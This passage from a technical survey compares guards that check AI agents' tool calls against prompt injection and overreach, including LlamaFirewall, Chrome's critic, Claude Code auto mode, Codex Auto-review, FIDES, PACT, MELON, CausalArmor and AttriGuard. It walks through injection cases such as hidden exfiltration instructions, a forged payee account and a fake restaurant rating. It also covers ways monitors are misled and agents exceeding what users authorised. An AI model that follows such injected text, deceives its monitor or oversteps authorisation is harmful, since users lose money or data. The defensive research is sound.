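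Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an agent planning a beach holiday. A travel site contains hidden instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. AlignmentCheck halts the run when the agent starts the summary. A guard that checks only finished tool calls would intervene later, once the agent had written the call to send the data.

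*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases. LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but this figure doesn't measure AlignmentCheck alone because LlamaFirewall also includes an injection classifier. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) called the alignment checks "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall*, although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

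The holiday example is fairly easy because the agent's reasoning visibly moves from hotels to chat history. An agent that had read the false account number would reason that an email gives Alice's account and that it should now pay her 80 euros, just as it would if the number were correct.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

A guard that reads the whole run may also read the attacker's text. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tried to avoid this in its browser. The model that plans the agent's actions has to read web pages, which exposes it to prompt injections. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action and rejects any that doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. After a rejection, the planning model gets feedback and tries again,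 and repeated failures can return control to the user.

Another component, which like the critic doesn't read untrusted pages, decides which websites are relevant to the task. It is designed to keep one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type, though the first version had only the second list. The agent also tries to ask the user's permission before it makes a payment or sends a message.

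In August 2026, the critic was part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for carrying out tasks on the web. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presents the critic as a main protection, alongside the limits on websites and human approval for high-stakes actions. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives error rates for the critic, so it is hard to tell how much it adds to the other layers.

### Permission checkers in coding agents

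Coding agents used to ask for permission before running many commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. To test how carefully people read them, Anthropic later ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts rejected it only about 5% of the time. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files, but the gap is large.

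Auto mode doesn't judge every call. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. For most other actions, a classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it then reasons about the same evidence at length before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect of the second stage:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
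| Missed: 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed: 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Falsely blocked: 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The second stage removes nearly all false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. A false block is also less disruptive because the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

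This classifier applies a stricter test than Task Shield. Anthropic instructs it to decide whether the user authorised an action, and being related to the user's goal isn't enough. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Task Shield would presumably give the deletion a positive score, since it is one way of cleaning up.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. The classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

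OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex, is called Auto-review. The agent works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and a second agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely this system interrupts the user. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven rejections, the agent finds a safer alternative, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

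Auto-review rejected 90.3% of synthetic actions in which the agent had overreached. It also rejected 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run hostile code, expose secrets or upload data. When the researchers included deletions and data tampering, the rejection rate for injections fell to 90.2%, which they attribute mainly to cases that weren't very serious. Yang and colleagues found much higher miss rates in both companies' checkers when requests didn't state their scope, so these figures probably reflect how well Auto-review catches recognisably dangerous commands more than how well it judges the limits of vague requests.

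### Isolation and context

The designs differ most in how much of the run the guard can read:

| Guard | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Tool list | The request and the tools' descriptions |
| Task Shield | Messages from the user and the agent, tool calls and tool results |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's objective and the run, including the agent's reasoning |
| Chrome's critic | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action |
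| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages, tool calls and some facts about the environment |
| Codex's Auto-review | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |

Chrome's critic receives no web content, so instructions on a page can't reach it. But it also can't evaluate details that appear only on the page. Suppose the user asks for the cheapest refundable ticket, and the agent proposes to buy one for 90 euros. The critic can confirm that buying a ticket serves the goal, but it can't check whether this is the right ticket unless the metadata includes the other fares and the refund terms.

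Anthropic accepts a similar drawback in hiding tool results from Claude Code's classifier. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own messages, so that claims such as "this target is definitely agent-owned" can't influence the classifier. AlignmentCheck, by contrast, examines the agent's reasoning for evidence that its goal has changed.

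When Anthropic compared several versions of its classifier, adding the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at catching overreach. This may be because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's own view of events more influence. Given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested, so it needs some knowledge of the user's goal.

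According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer reads more, including tool results, and can run its own read-only checks, so it could look up who owns the job before allowing the agent to cancel it. But a guard that reads tool results may also read text written to deceive it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but don't specify whether hostile tool results were responsible.

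The published tests don't show which approach is safer. Claude Code did better than Codex in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but the Claude models resisted almost every attack even without a guard, so the difference can't be attributed to what the guards read.

Isolation is also incomplete, because a guard that checks a tool call's arguments has to read them. If an injection made the agent copy a message for the guard into the body of an email, a guard that checked the body would read that message. Chrome's critic may be less exposed, depending on what the metadata it receives contains.

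Ordinary software can collect facts that give a guard some context without making it read hostile text. Anthropic now tells its classifier whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command could discard unsaved work. After Anthropic added this sort of information and made other changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. For Alice's payment, software could check whether the user had paid the same account before, though this would help only if the user had paid Alice in the past.

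### When the attack uses the same tool

A goal check is weakest when the attacker and the user want the agent to take the same kind of action. Weng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. An attacker has added a note to the bill asking the agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. The tool filter allows `send_money` because the user's task needs it, so the second payment passes too. Across the study's 320 attacked cases, the filter cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 8.8%, but it could not reject a harmful call to a permitted tool.

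Enforcing the list more strictly doesn't help. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, every attack that succeeded despite the kernel's restrictions used only functions the user's task needed. About half called `send_money` with the attacker as the recipient. The kernel enforced the list correctly, but permission to call `send_money` doesn't specify who may receive the money.

A guard that judges the whole call is more likely to catch the second payment in the electricity bill example, because the user asked the agent to pay one bill and this payment goes to a different account. The guard could still accept it, because a service charge sounds like part of paying a bill, and under Task Shield's rule even a small contribution to the goal is enough.

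The attack on Alice's payment is harder to notice because it adds no calls and changes only the account number. A guard that reads only the request and the call has nothing to compare the number with. A guard that also reads the inbox finds two emails, each giving an account number for Alice, and paying either account would appear to serve the user's goal equally well. The guard must identify who sent each email to choose between them.

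## Checking where recipients and values came from

If two emails give different account numbers for Alice, a guard needs provenance, the record of where each part of a tool call came from, to choose between them. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from an untrusted source, so a record of which tools the agent used isn't enough.

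In Alice's case, the user supplied the instruction to pay, the entity to pay (Alice) and one argument value, the 80 euros. The other value, the account number, came from an email. An attacker can change any of these separately. An email asking the agent to pay Alice a second time supplies only an instruction, since the amount and the account are still correct. The false account number changes the entity, because someone other than Alice gets the money. An email claiming that the user now owes her 90 euros changes a value.

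### Labels that follow data through a run

Information-flow control, a long-established method in computer security, uses inherited labels like those in GAAP. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, with a system called FIDES. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When an agent combines x and y into z, z is untrusted if either source is, and

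readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

FIDES can enforce two policies before a call runs. The integrity policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if it depends on trusted data alone. The confidentiality policy allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read that data.

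Simply labelling the whole conversation would stop the agent from paying Alice or writing to her once it had read emails from outsiders. Those emails are untrusted, and whatever the model writes after reading them inherits that label, because there is no precise way to determine which parts of its input affected its output. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract something from it. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both FIDES and CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and others, as implementations of it. CaMeL works out the expected steps and data flows from the user's request and then enforces them,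 according to *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026).

These labels can't be used to distinguish Alice's account number from the attacker's, because both numbers came from emails and carry the same label. The second model extracts a number from the emails, and FIDES stores it in a new variable labeled "untrusted". The main model then calls `send_money` with 80 euros and that variable. If the policy requires a trusted account number, it blocks the payment even when the number is Alice's, but if it accepts an untrusted one, it also allows payment to the attacker.

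FIDES can relax the rule for answers that carry little information. A policy could accept a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, extracted from untrusted text, since an attacker can do little with either. This would let the agent choose among payees the user has already saved, but it wouldn't help with a new account number.

Integrity labels can also list everyone who could have written a piece of data. Alice's real number would then be labeled {Alice} and the false one {attacker}, and a policy could reject any number that someone other than Alice or the user could have written. For this to work, the mail program must authenticate the senders, and the second model must read each email separately, because a number extracted from both together would be labeled {Alice, attacker}. The policy must also state that Alice is entitled to supply her own account number, because the label only shows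 who could have written it.

For the email to Alice, the confidentiality policy, like GAAP, can't separate the free hours from the clinic visit, so it blocks both if only the user may read the calendar. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to a command shell for agents, describes a looser rule that requires only one of the two policies to hold. Under this rule, the agent could send Alice calendar data as long as no untrusted data had influenced the call. Costa and colleagues reason that a disclosure made in a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional, but agents often disclose things like the clinic visit by mistake when nobody is attacking them.

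With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a basic planner, on average 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Its guarantee covers data that flows directly into a call, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools.

### A separate rule for each argument

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that a guard must therefore check each argument separately. Their guard, PACT, gives every argument a role, such as target (a recipient, account or web address), command, credential or content. Each role has a minimum level of trust, and trust runs from the system's own constants through the user and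 tool outputs to external text. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps both sets of origins and the lower level of trust:

merge((O₁, τ₁), (O₂, τ₂)) = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)),

where O is the set of origins and τ the level of trust. An attacker therefore can't launder a value by passing it through several tools.

In 17 constructed scenarios where the researchers supplied correct labels, PACT allowed every legitimate call and blocked every attack. The researchers' versions of CaMeL and FIDES, which judged whole calls, made mistakes. This comparison is unfair to FIDES, because Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message.

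In AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against PACT or CaMeL with the three strongest models tested. Agents completed 38.1–46.4% of tasks with PACT, 28.9–30.9% with CaMeL and 46.4–59.8% with no defence. But only 3.7–11.1% of attacks succeeded without a defence, so the test is much better at measuring lost utility than protection. PACT inferred the role and provenance labels in this test. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance to 77.4%.

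PACT would let calendar data into the body of Alice's email but require a trusted address. It would block her payment because an account number is a target and the one she is using comes from an email. PACT allows an exception if a trusted procedure certifies the value for that role. A bank's check that the account holder's name matches Alice's could qualify.

### Traceable evidence for each part of a call

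Instead of asking whether a source is trusted, a guard can ask whether the context contains evidence for the call at all. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, propose ProvenanceGuard for agents that misunderstand a request without being attacked. It checks calls that change something outside the agent, and blocks a call that fails any of these conditions:

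1. The tool is documented, and its function is relevant to a subtask that contributes to the user's request.
2. The arguments together are suitable for that subtask, and each value can be derived from the request or an earlier tool result.
3. No different call meets the same conditions, so the context leaves only one reasonable way to proceed.

If a user asks the agent to request 30 dollars from Daniel, a call that sends him money fails the first condition. Paying 300 dollars when the user said 30 fails the second. A value doesn't have to appear word for word, so 1,700 dollars is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at 850 dollars. The third condition applies to vague instructions such as "handle it", which could mean paying a request or declining it. The model that checks this condition isn't given the proposed call, so it can't simply justify the agent's choice.

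The second condition exempts arguments that the agent is expected to write, such as the body of an email, so ProvenanceGuard would not look for evidence that the user wanted to mention the clinic.

The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a model a single direct question and with giving it a single prompt containing all the conditions. They used recorded runs from Agent-SafetyBench, in which the requests lack necessary information, and from WorkBench, which has office tasks with known correct actions. They averaged the results over 11 models.

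| Check | Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | Bad runs missed, WorkBench | Good runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | Successful runs stopped, WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 44.3% | 32.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| All conditions in one prompt | 14.7% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 36.8% |
| ProvenanceGuard | 2.1% | 18.7% | 14.5% | 13.0% |

The largest improvement is on Agent-SafetyBench, where the fault is missing information, which the third condition checks for. The false-block rate there is based on only 34 good runs. Strong models benefited less on WorkBench, where GPT-5 missed more bad runs with ProvenanceGuard (7.4%) than with the direct question (2.3%). GPT-5 also reconstructed the agents' plans after seeing the proposed calls, which may have made some bad calls look better planned than they were. The test contains no attacks, so it has no attack success rate.

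Both account numbers satisfy the second condition, because each appears in an email. The third condition could still prevent the false payment, because the guard should find two equally well-supported calls, one for each account, and would then block the payment and ask the user. If Alice had never emailed her number, however, the attacker's would be the only candidate, and the false payment would satisfy all three conditions.

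### Comparing a run with earlier legitimate runs

Agent-Sentry, a different system from AgentSentry, learns what normal provenance looks like. The agent must declare the source of each argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The guard turns these declarations into a graph, with the user's request and the tool calls as nodes and an arrow wherever one supplies a value to another. It then decides in up to three stages:

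1. A classifier compares the graph with those from earlier legitimate and attacked runs, and allows the call, blocks it or marks it ambiguous. It uses features such as how many sensitive arguments came from untrusted sources, but it doesn't interpret the retrieved text.
2. For an ambiguous call, ordinary code checks whether the sensitive values appeared in earlier legitimate runs and came from trusted sources this time.
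3. If the call is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request and short excerpts from the sources.

Sequeira and colleagues built one classifier with machine learning and another from 11 handwritten tests. The original tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn produced too few legitimate runs to learn from, so the researchers had a model generate hundreds of new tasks for the agents. They then replayed recorded runs through the guard and measured utility as the share of legitimate runs it let through.

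| Guard | Test runs | Attacks blocked | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, machine learning | Generated tasks, held out | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Agent-Sentry, handwritten tests | Generated tasks, held out | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Agent-Sentry, machine learning | Original tasks, held out | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, handwritten tests | Original tasks, held out | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, handwritten tests | Original tasks, also used for fitting | 94.3% | 95.1% |
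| Progent | Original tasks | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CaMeL | Original tasks | 99.3% | 31.0% |

The paper's headline figures, 94.3% and 95.1%, come from runs that the researchers also used to fit the guard. On held-out runs, the guard blocked more attacks than Progent but had lower utility.

The drop from generated to original tasks matters for Alice's case. Most generated requests state at least one sensitive value, such as the account to pay. The original requests, like Alice's, leave such values to a file or message, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", so legitimate calls are harder for the classifier to tell from attacks.

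With the machine-learning classifier, only 3.1% of actions in the generated tasks reached the language model. But the language model alone, with a carefully tuned prompt, did about as well as the full system, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs. With an untuned prompt, it blocked 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs. The first two stages therefore seem to improve speed and reduce dependence on the prompt more than they improve accuracy.

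Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own account of its sources, which an attacker may influence. Ordinary code checks some of these claims, for instance by searching untrusted text for a value that the agent says came from the user, but Agent-Sentry still relies on the agent's account.

If Alice's payment reached the language model, the model would check whether the account number came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives instructions. This check could catch a line in a bill such as "use this account instead". But the malicious email about Alice could state its number as plainly as the real one does. Sequeira and colleagues concede that their test won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks real.

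### Trusted values that nobody authorised

A value can come from a trusted source and still be wrong. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) calls such a value trusted but unauthorised. Checking provenance alone can't catch the error, because the directory is a trusted source of addresses.

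The IntentFlow guard first has a model turn the request into an intent contract, which lists the permitted action and the expected recipients, file paths and other entities. A directory written by hand resolves phrases such as "my manager". Before each call, the guard checks every authority-bearing argument, one that determines whom or what the call reaches. The argument's value must match the contract or appear in the request, and its source must be acceptable for that argument. If either check fails, the guard blocks the call or, in one version, may ask the user.

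A provenance check allowed all 50 attacks that used trusted but unauthorised values. IntentFlow blocked all 50 attacks and allowed all 50 legitimate tasks. A simplified CaMeL-style check, which required values to appear word for word in the request, also blocked all the attacks but rejected 16 of the legitimate tasks.

In the main test of 200 varied attacks, 50.5% succeeded against provenance checks alone, 37.0% against intent checks alone and 12.0% against IntentFlow, which uses both and also inspects database queries. The 24 attacks that succeeded against IntentFlow all changed the content of a message, file or event, which it mostly doesn't check. IntentFlow allowed all 200 matching legitimate tasks and 46 of 50 harder ones.

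Requests that name a service for the agent to query were harder for IntentFlow. In a separate test of 30 attacks and 30 legitimate requests, it stopped every attack but allowed only 14 of the legitimate requests (46.7%), because it often couldn't resolve the service's address. When it could ask the user to confirm unresolved cases, 28 legitimate requests succeeded (93.3%) and it still stopped every attack. That result assumes the user always answers correctly, which is optimistic given how rarely Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands.

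In these tests, the researchers also gave IntentFlow correct contracts, correct argument roles and, except in the 50 trusted-value attacks, labels showing which documents contained injections. When they inferred the roles for six other tools, they missed 25.9% of authority-bearing arguments, all of which would have escaped the strict check. They haven't tested the whole system with both inferred contracts and inferred roles.

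If IntentFlow's directory already linked Alice's name to her account, it would allow a payment to the real number and block one to the false number. Otherwise it would block both or ask the user, who would need an independent way to know which number was Alice's.

### Whether the call should happen at all

An email asking the agent to pay Alice again could lead to a call in which every value is correct and authorised. A tool's name may also come from a trusted list even though a stranger's message led the agent to choose it. Neither Fan and colleagues' guarantees nor Ameur and colleagues' cover attacks on the choice of tool. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore tracks what influenced a choice as well as where its text came from. Weng and colleagues' system, ARGUS, also records what influenced the agent's decisions.

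Santos-Grueiro's guard requires separate authority for a call's protected arguments, for its effect and for making the call. The authority to make a call is used up when the call runs, so the agent can't reuse permission for one payment to make another. In 400 coding episodes, the guard let through no unauthorised actions, and the agent completed the task safely in 231.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of the same name that freezes a call's proposed arguments, then checks both where the data came from and whether the user authorized the call's effects. The path check looks for routes by which untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect, and proposes a way to cut them, usually by blocking the call. The effect check lists what the call would do and compares this with a permission derived only from the user's authenticated request. The permission limits the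 purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration, so it could rule out a second payment to Alice.

The certified version of PACE always preserves the cut and has a conditional proof that represented data can't travel along a forbidden route. The version used in the experiments can restore a blocked call if the effect check approves it, so this part of the proof doesn't apply to restored calls.

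The researchers tested the second version on eight benchmarks with three models. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. For the most successful type of attack on each model in AgentDojo, the results were:

| Model | Attack success: none | CaMeL | PACE | Utility: none | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
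| DeepSeek | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| ChatGPT | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

With two of the models, CaMeL let through far more attacks here than in the tests by Fan and colleagues or Sequeira and colleagues. The studies used different models and attacks, so CaMeL's score in any one rival's study is weak evidence about CaMeL itself.

Li and colleagues also tested PACE's parts separately with the Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, the path check and the effect check each stopped every attack when used alone, but the path check reduced utility from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the effect check kept it at 64.6%. The full system reached 67.2%. Knowing what the user authorised evidently matters more here than knowing that untrusted data influenced the call, since untrusted data influences most useful calls too. The full system was no more secure than the best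 smaller combination of its parts.

PACE's permission for Alice's payment can limit the amount to 80 euros and the number of payments to one. The request contains no account number, so the guard would still need another trusted record to identify her account.

### Screening what the agent reads

A guard that checks only the proposed call may approve a harmful action if the record the call is based on is false. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One merchant writes in its own description tags that the platform has raised its rating to 4.9. The agent relies on this claim and orders there, although the merchant's actual rating is 3.9 and another restaurant has 4.5. A guard that compares the order with the user's request and the corrupted record finds nothing wrong.

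Their system, PIPES, checks tool results before the agent reads them. For each field or message, a language model checks that the content is the kind of information normally found there and that it doesn't contradict or override a more trusted source. Merchants may describe their food in the tags, but they have no authority over the platform's ratings, so PIPES removes the claim and would do so even if it were true.

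Some tools return fields with fixed meanings, so a developer can write these expectations in advance. An email could be about anything, so PIPES derives the expectations from the agent's earlier steps. If the agent opened the inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, the email should contain a code and come from GitHub.

The researchers tested PIPES on two benchmarks, VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel booking, and AgentDyn. The attacker controlled one field or message and could revise its text up to ten times after seeing the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. The agent ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. These are averages over the three parts of each benchmark:

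| Defence | Attack success, VitaBench | Attack success, AgentDyn | Utility, VitaBench | Utility, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 96.7% |
| Guard on proposed calls | 38.6% | 3.3% | 84.9% | 80.0% |
| PIPES | 2.8% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

Across both benchmarks, PIPES reduced attack success from 84.7% to 2.3%, while average utility changed from 90.6% to 92.5%. The guard on proposed calls did much worse on VitaBench than on AgentDyn, which is consistent with a false record making the attacker's preferred order look legitimate. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, PIPES reduced attack success from 21.6% to 1.1%. Gemma also wrote the attacks in both tests, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often. Each part of AgentDyn had only 20 cases.

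PIPES is promising for Alice's payment because it can use the sender as evidence. When the agent searches the inbox for Alice's account number, PIPES should predict that the message will come from Alice. If the mail program authenticates senders, PIPES can remove the stranger's email and leave the agent with only the real number. But PIPES doesn't check whether a claim is true. If the attacker had broken into Alice's mail account, the false number would come from the expected sender and look like the expected kind of information, so PIPES could let it through.

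## Testing what caused a tool call by changing the context

A counterfactual test changes part of what an agent has read and checks whether the agent still proposes the same call. Suppose Alice's agent has read her emails and proposes a payment of 80 euros. Software can hide Alice's request, leave the emails in place and run the model again. If the model still proposes the payment, her request isn't causing it, so the emails must contain an instruction to pay.

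A test can also keep the request and remove or weaken the emails to see whether the call depends on them. Hiding the request shows whether the emails alone are enough to produce the call. The result of removing the emails is harder to interpret, because even a legitimate payment to Alice needs the email that contains her account number.

Asking the agent why it proposed a call would take less computation than rerunning it with a changed context. But He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that an agent under an attacker's control can invent a reason that makes a malicious call look justified.

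### Hiding the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a successful injection makes the agent's next action almost independent of the user's request. If T is the request, A the agent's earlier actions and O the tool results, then during a successful attack

P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O).

In an ordinary run, the action is much more likely with the request than without it. Their guard, MELON, uses this difference at each step:

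1. The agent proposes its next action as usual.
2. In a second, masked run, the same model receives all the tool results so far as a single text. A neutral task that normally needs no tools replaces the user's request, and MELON leaves out the agent's earlier actions.
3. MELON adds any tool calls from the masked run to a cache, which it keeps for later steps.
4. It compares each call the agent proposed with every call in the cache. An embedding model turns each call into a vector, so that similar texts get similar vectors. For a proposed call c and a cached call h, with vectors φ(c) and φ(h), the similarity is φ(c)·φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|). MELON raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold θ.

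MELON gives the masked run a neutral task because a model with no task tended to treat the tool results as examples and make arbitrary calls. It uses a cache because the masked run, with no user task to do, may follow an injected instruction at once, while the real agent gets to it several steps later. MELON also ignores the text around the calls, since the two runs may word their replies differently while making the same call.

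A simpler guard could raise an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool. Zhu and colleagues rejected this because many injections cause tool calls in the masked run but don't divert the real agent, and stopping the agent in those cases would interrupt the user unnecessarily.

If a stranger's email tells Alice's agent to send 80 euros to a certain account, the agent will probably propose that payment in the masked run, and MELON will catch it if it proposes the same payment in the original run. If the email only states a false account number for Alice, the agent has no reason to pay anyone in the masked run, so the cache stays empty and MELON allows the payment.

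MELON can also block legitimate calls. If the user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email, the masked run may carry them out too. And if the cache contains a payment to the attacker, the correct payment to Alice might be similar enough to exceed the threshold.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a version that also added a defensive prompt cut the attack success rate to 0.32%, with utility of 68.72%.

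### Measuring how much each text matters

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence on a scale. Their guard, CausalArmor, checks only privileged calls, such as those that send, write or execute something. It removes one piece of context at a time, a method called leave-one-out. Let C be the whole context, Y the proposed call, and X either the user's request or one tool result. The support that X gives the call is

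Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in the call, so that long calls don't get larger scores. Writing the result as Δ̄, with U for the user's request and S for a tool result, it flags S if

Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ.

With the margin τ at zero, CausalArmor flags any tool result that supports the call more than the request does. A higher τ makes it flag more. Here are invented figures for a correct payment to Alice, with a call 40 tokens long:

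| Context | Log-probability of the call | Support per token from the removed text |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −4 | – |
| Without the user's request | −24 | 0.5 |
| Without Alice's email | −44 | 1.0 |

CausalArmor would flag Alice's genuine email here, because nothing else in the context makes the digits of her account number likely. If the user had typed the number, removing the email would barely change how likely those digits are, and CausalArmor would allow the call.

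A flag triggers a rewrite instead of blocking the call. A language model removes instructions from the flagged text and keeps the facts, and the agent then proposes its next action again. Alice's payment could still go ahead if the rewrite preserved her account number, but the rewrite might also preserve the attacker's number if that looked like a fact too.

CausalArmor also deletes any reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the flagged text. In one run, a landlord's notice contained a false "preview mode" message with an instruction to make a payment to unlock it. CausalArmor removed the instruction, but the agent still made the payment because its earlier reasoning contained the plan. Deleting such reasoning lowered the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

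Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities this method needs, so a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, calculates them instead. This works only if the same texts influence both models. In Kim and colleagues' tests, substitute models with more than 8 billion parameters detected most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion detected nearly all.

The researchers also prove a limit on the risk. Over T steps with M possible malicious actions,

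P(attack succeeds) ≤ T · M · e^−(β+γ).

Here β measures how strongly the agent prefers the correct action once the flagged text is gone, and γ measures how much the rewritten text adds to that preference. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.23%. But the proof assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the rewriting works.

CausalArmor reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 32.47% to 0.62%. Without an attack, utility rose from 53.6% to 56.3% for that model, but fell from 89.4% to 82.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 92.8% to 86.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

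### Weakening outside instructions

Removing an email also removes the facts in it. He and colleagues' guard, AttriGuard, tries to keep the facts and weaken only the text's power to direct the agent. A language model rewrites each tool result in up to three ways:

- It turns structured data, which can resemble a tool call, into ordinary sentences.
- It turns commands into descriptions. An order to send a report, for example, becomes a remark that the text calls for sending one.
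- In the strictest setting, it also weakens reasons, so that a payment "required" for the task becomes one that the text claims is relevant to it.

The agent's model then chooses its next action again, this time using the user's request, the rewritten results and the agent's actual earlier actions. AttriGuard keeps the earlier actions fixed because two independent runs soon diverge for harmless reasons.

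AttriGuard allows a proposed call if the replay contains exactly the same call. If the replay uses the same tool with different arguments, another language model judges whether the proposed call still fits the request. If the replay doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call, returns an empty result with a warning, and lets the agent continue.

The agent keeps working from the original text, since rewriting can lose details. In one test with GPT-4.1 mini, agents that worked only from the rewritten text completed 61.8% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 70.6% under the normal arrangement. With only the first kind of rewriting, 12.17% of attacks succeeded, but adding the second kind stopped them all.

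AttriGuard stopped all four types of static attack on AgentDojo. Utility without an attack rose from 57.6% to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers expect more false blocks in long tasks because every legitimate call must pass another replay.

These results leave out some of the hardest cases. Before testing, He and colleagues removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attacked cases, either because the attack needed no tool or because the user had let outside content decide what the agent should do. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

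The exclusion also covers requests that let outside content fully determine a critical argument, if the attacker's goal is to control that argument. Alice's payment is one such request because an email supplies the account number. A plain statement of an account number contains no command for the replay to weaken, so the agent could still pay either account when the replay is run. Choosing between the accounts still requires checking where each number came from.

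### Four replays after a tool result

AgentSentry (not the similarly named Agent-Sentry, which learns from earlier runs) combines a hidden request with cleaned tool results. After a tool returns something, it compares the agent's choices under four conditions, without executing any of the replayed calls:

| Replay | What the model is asked | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Original |
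| 2 | A probe | Original |
| 3 | The probe | Cleaned |
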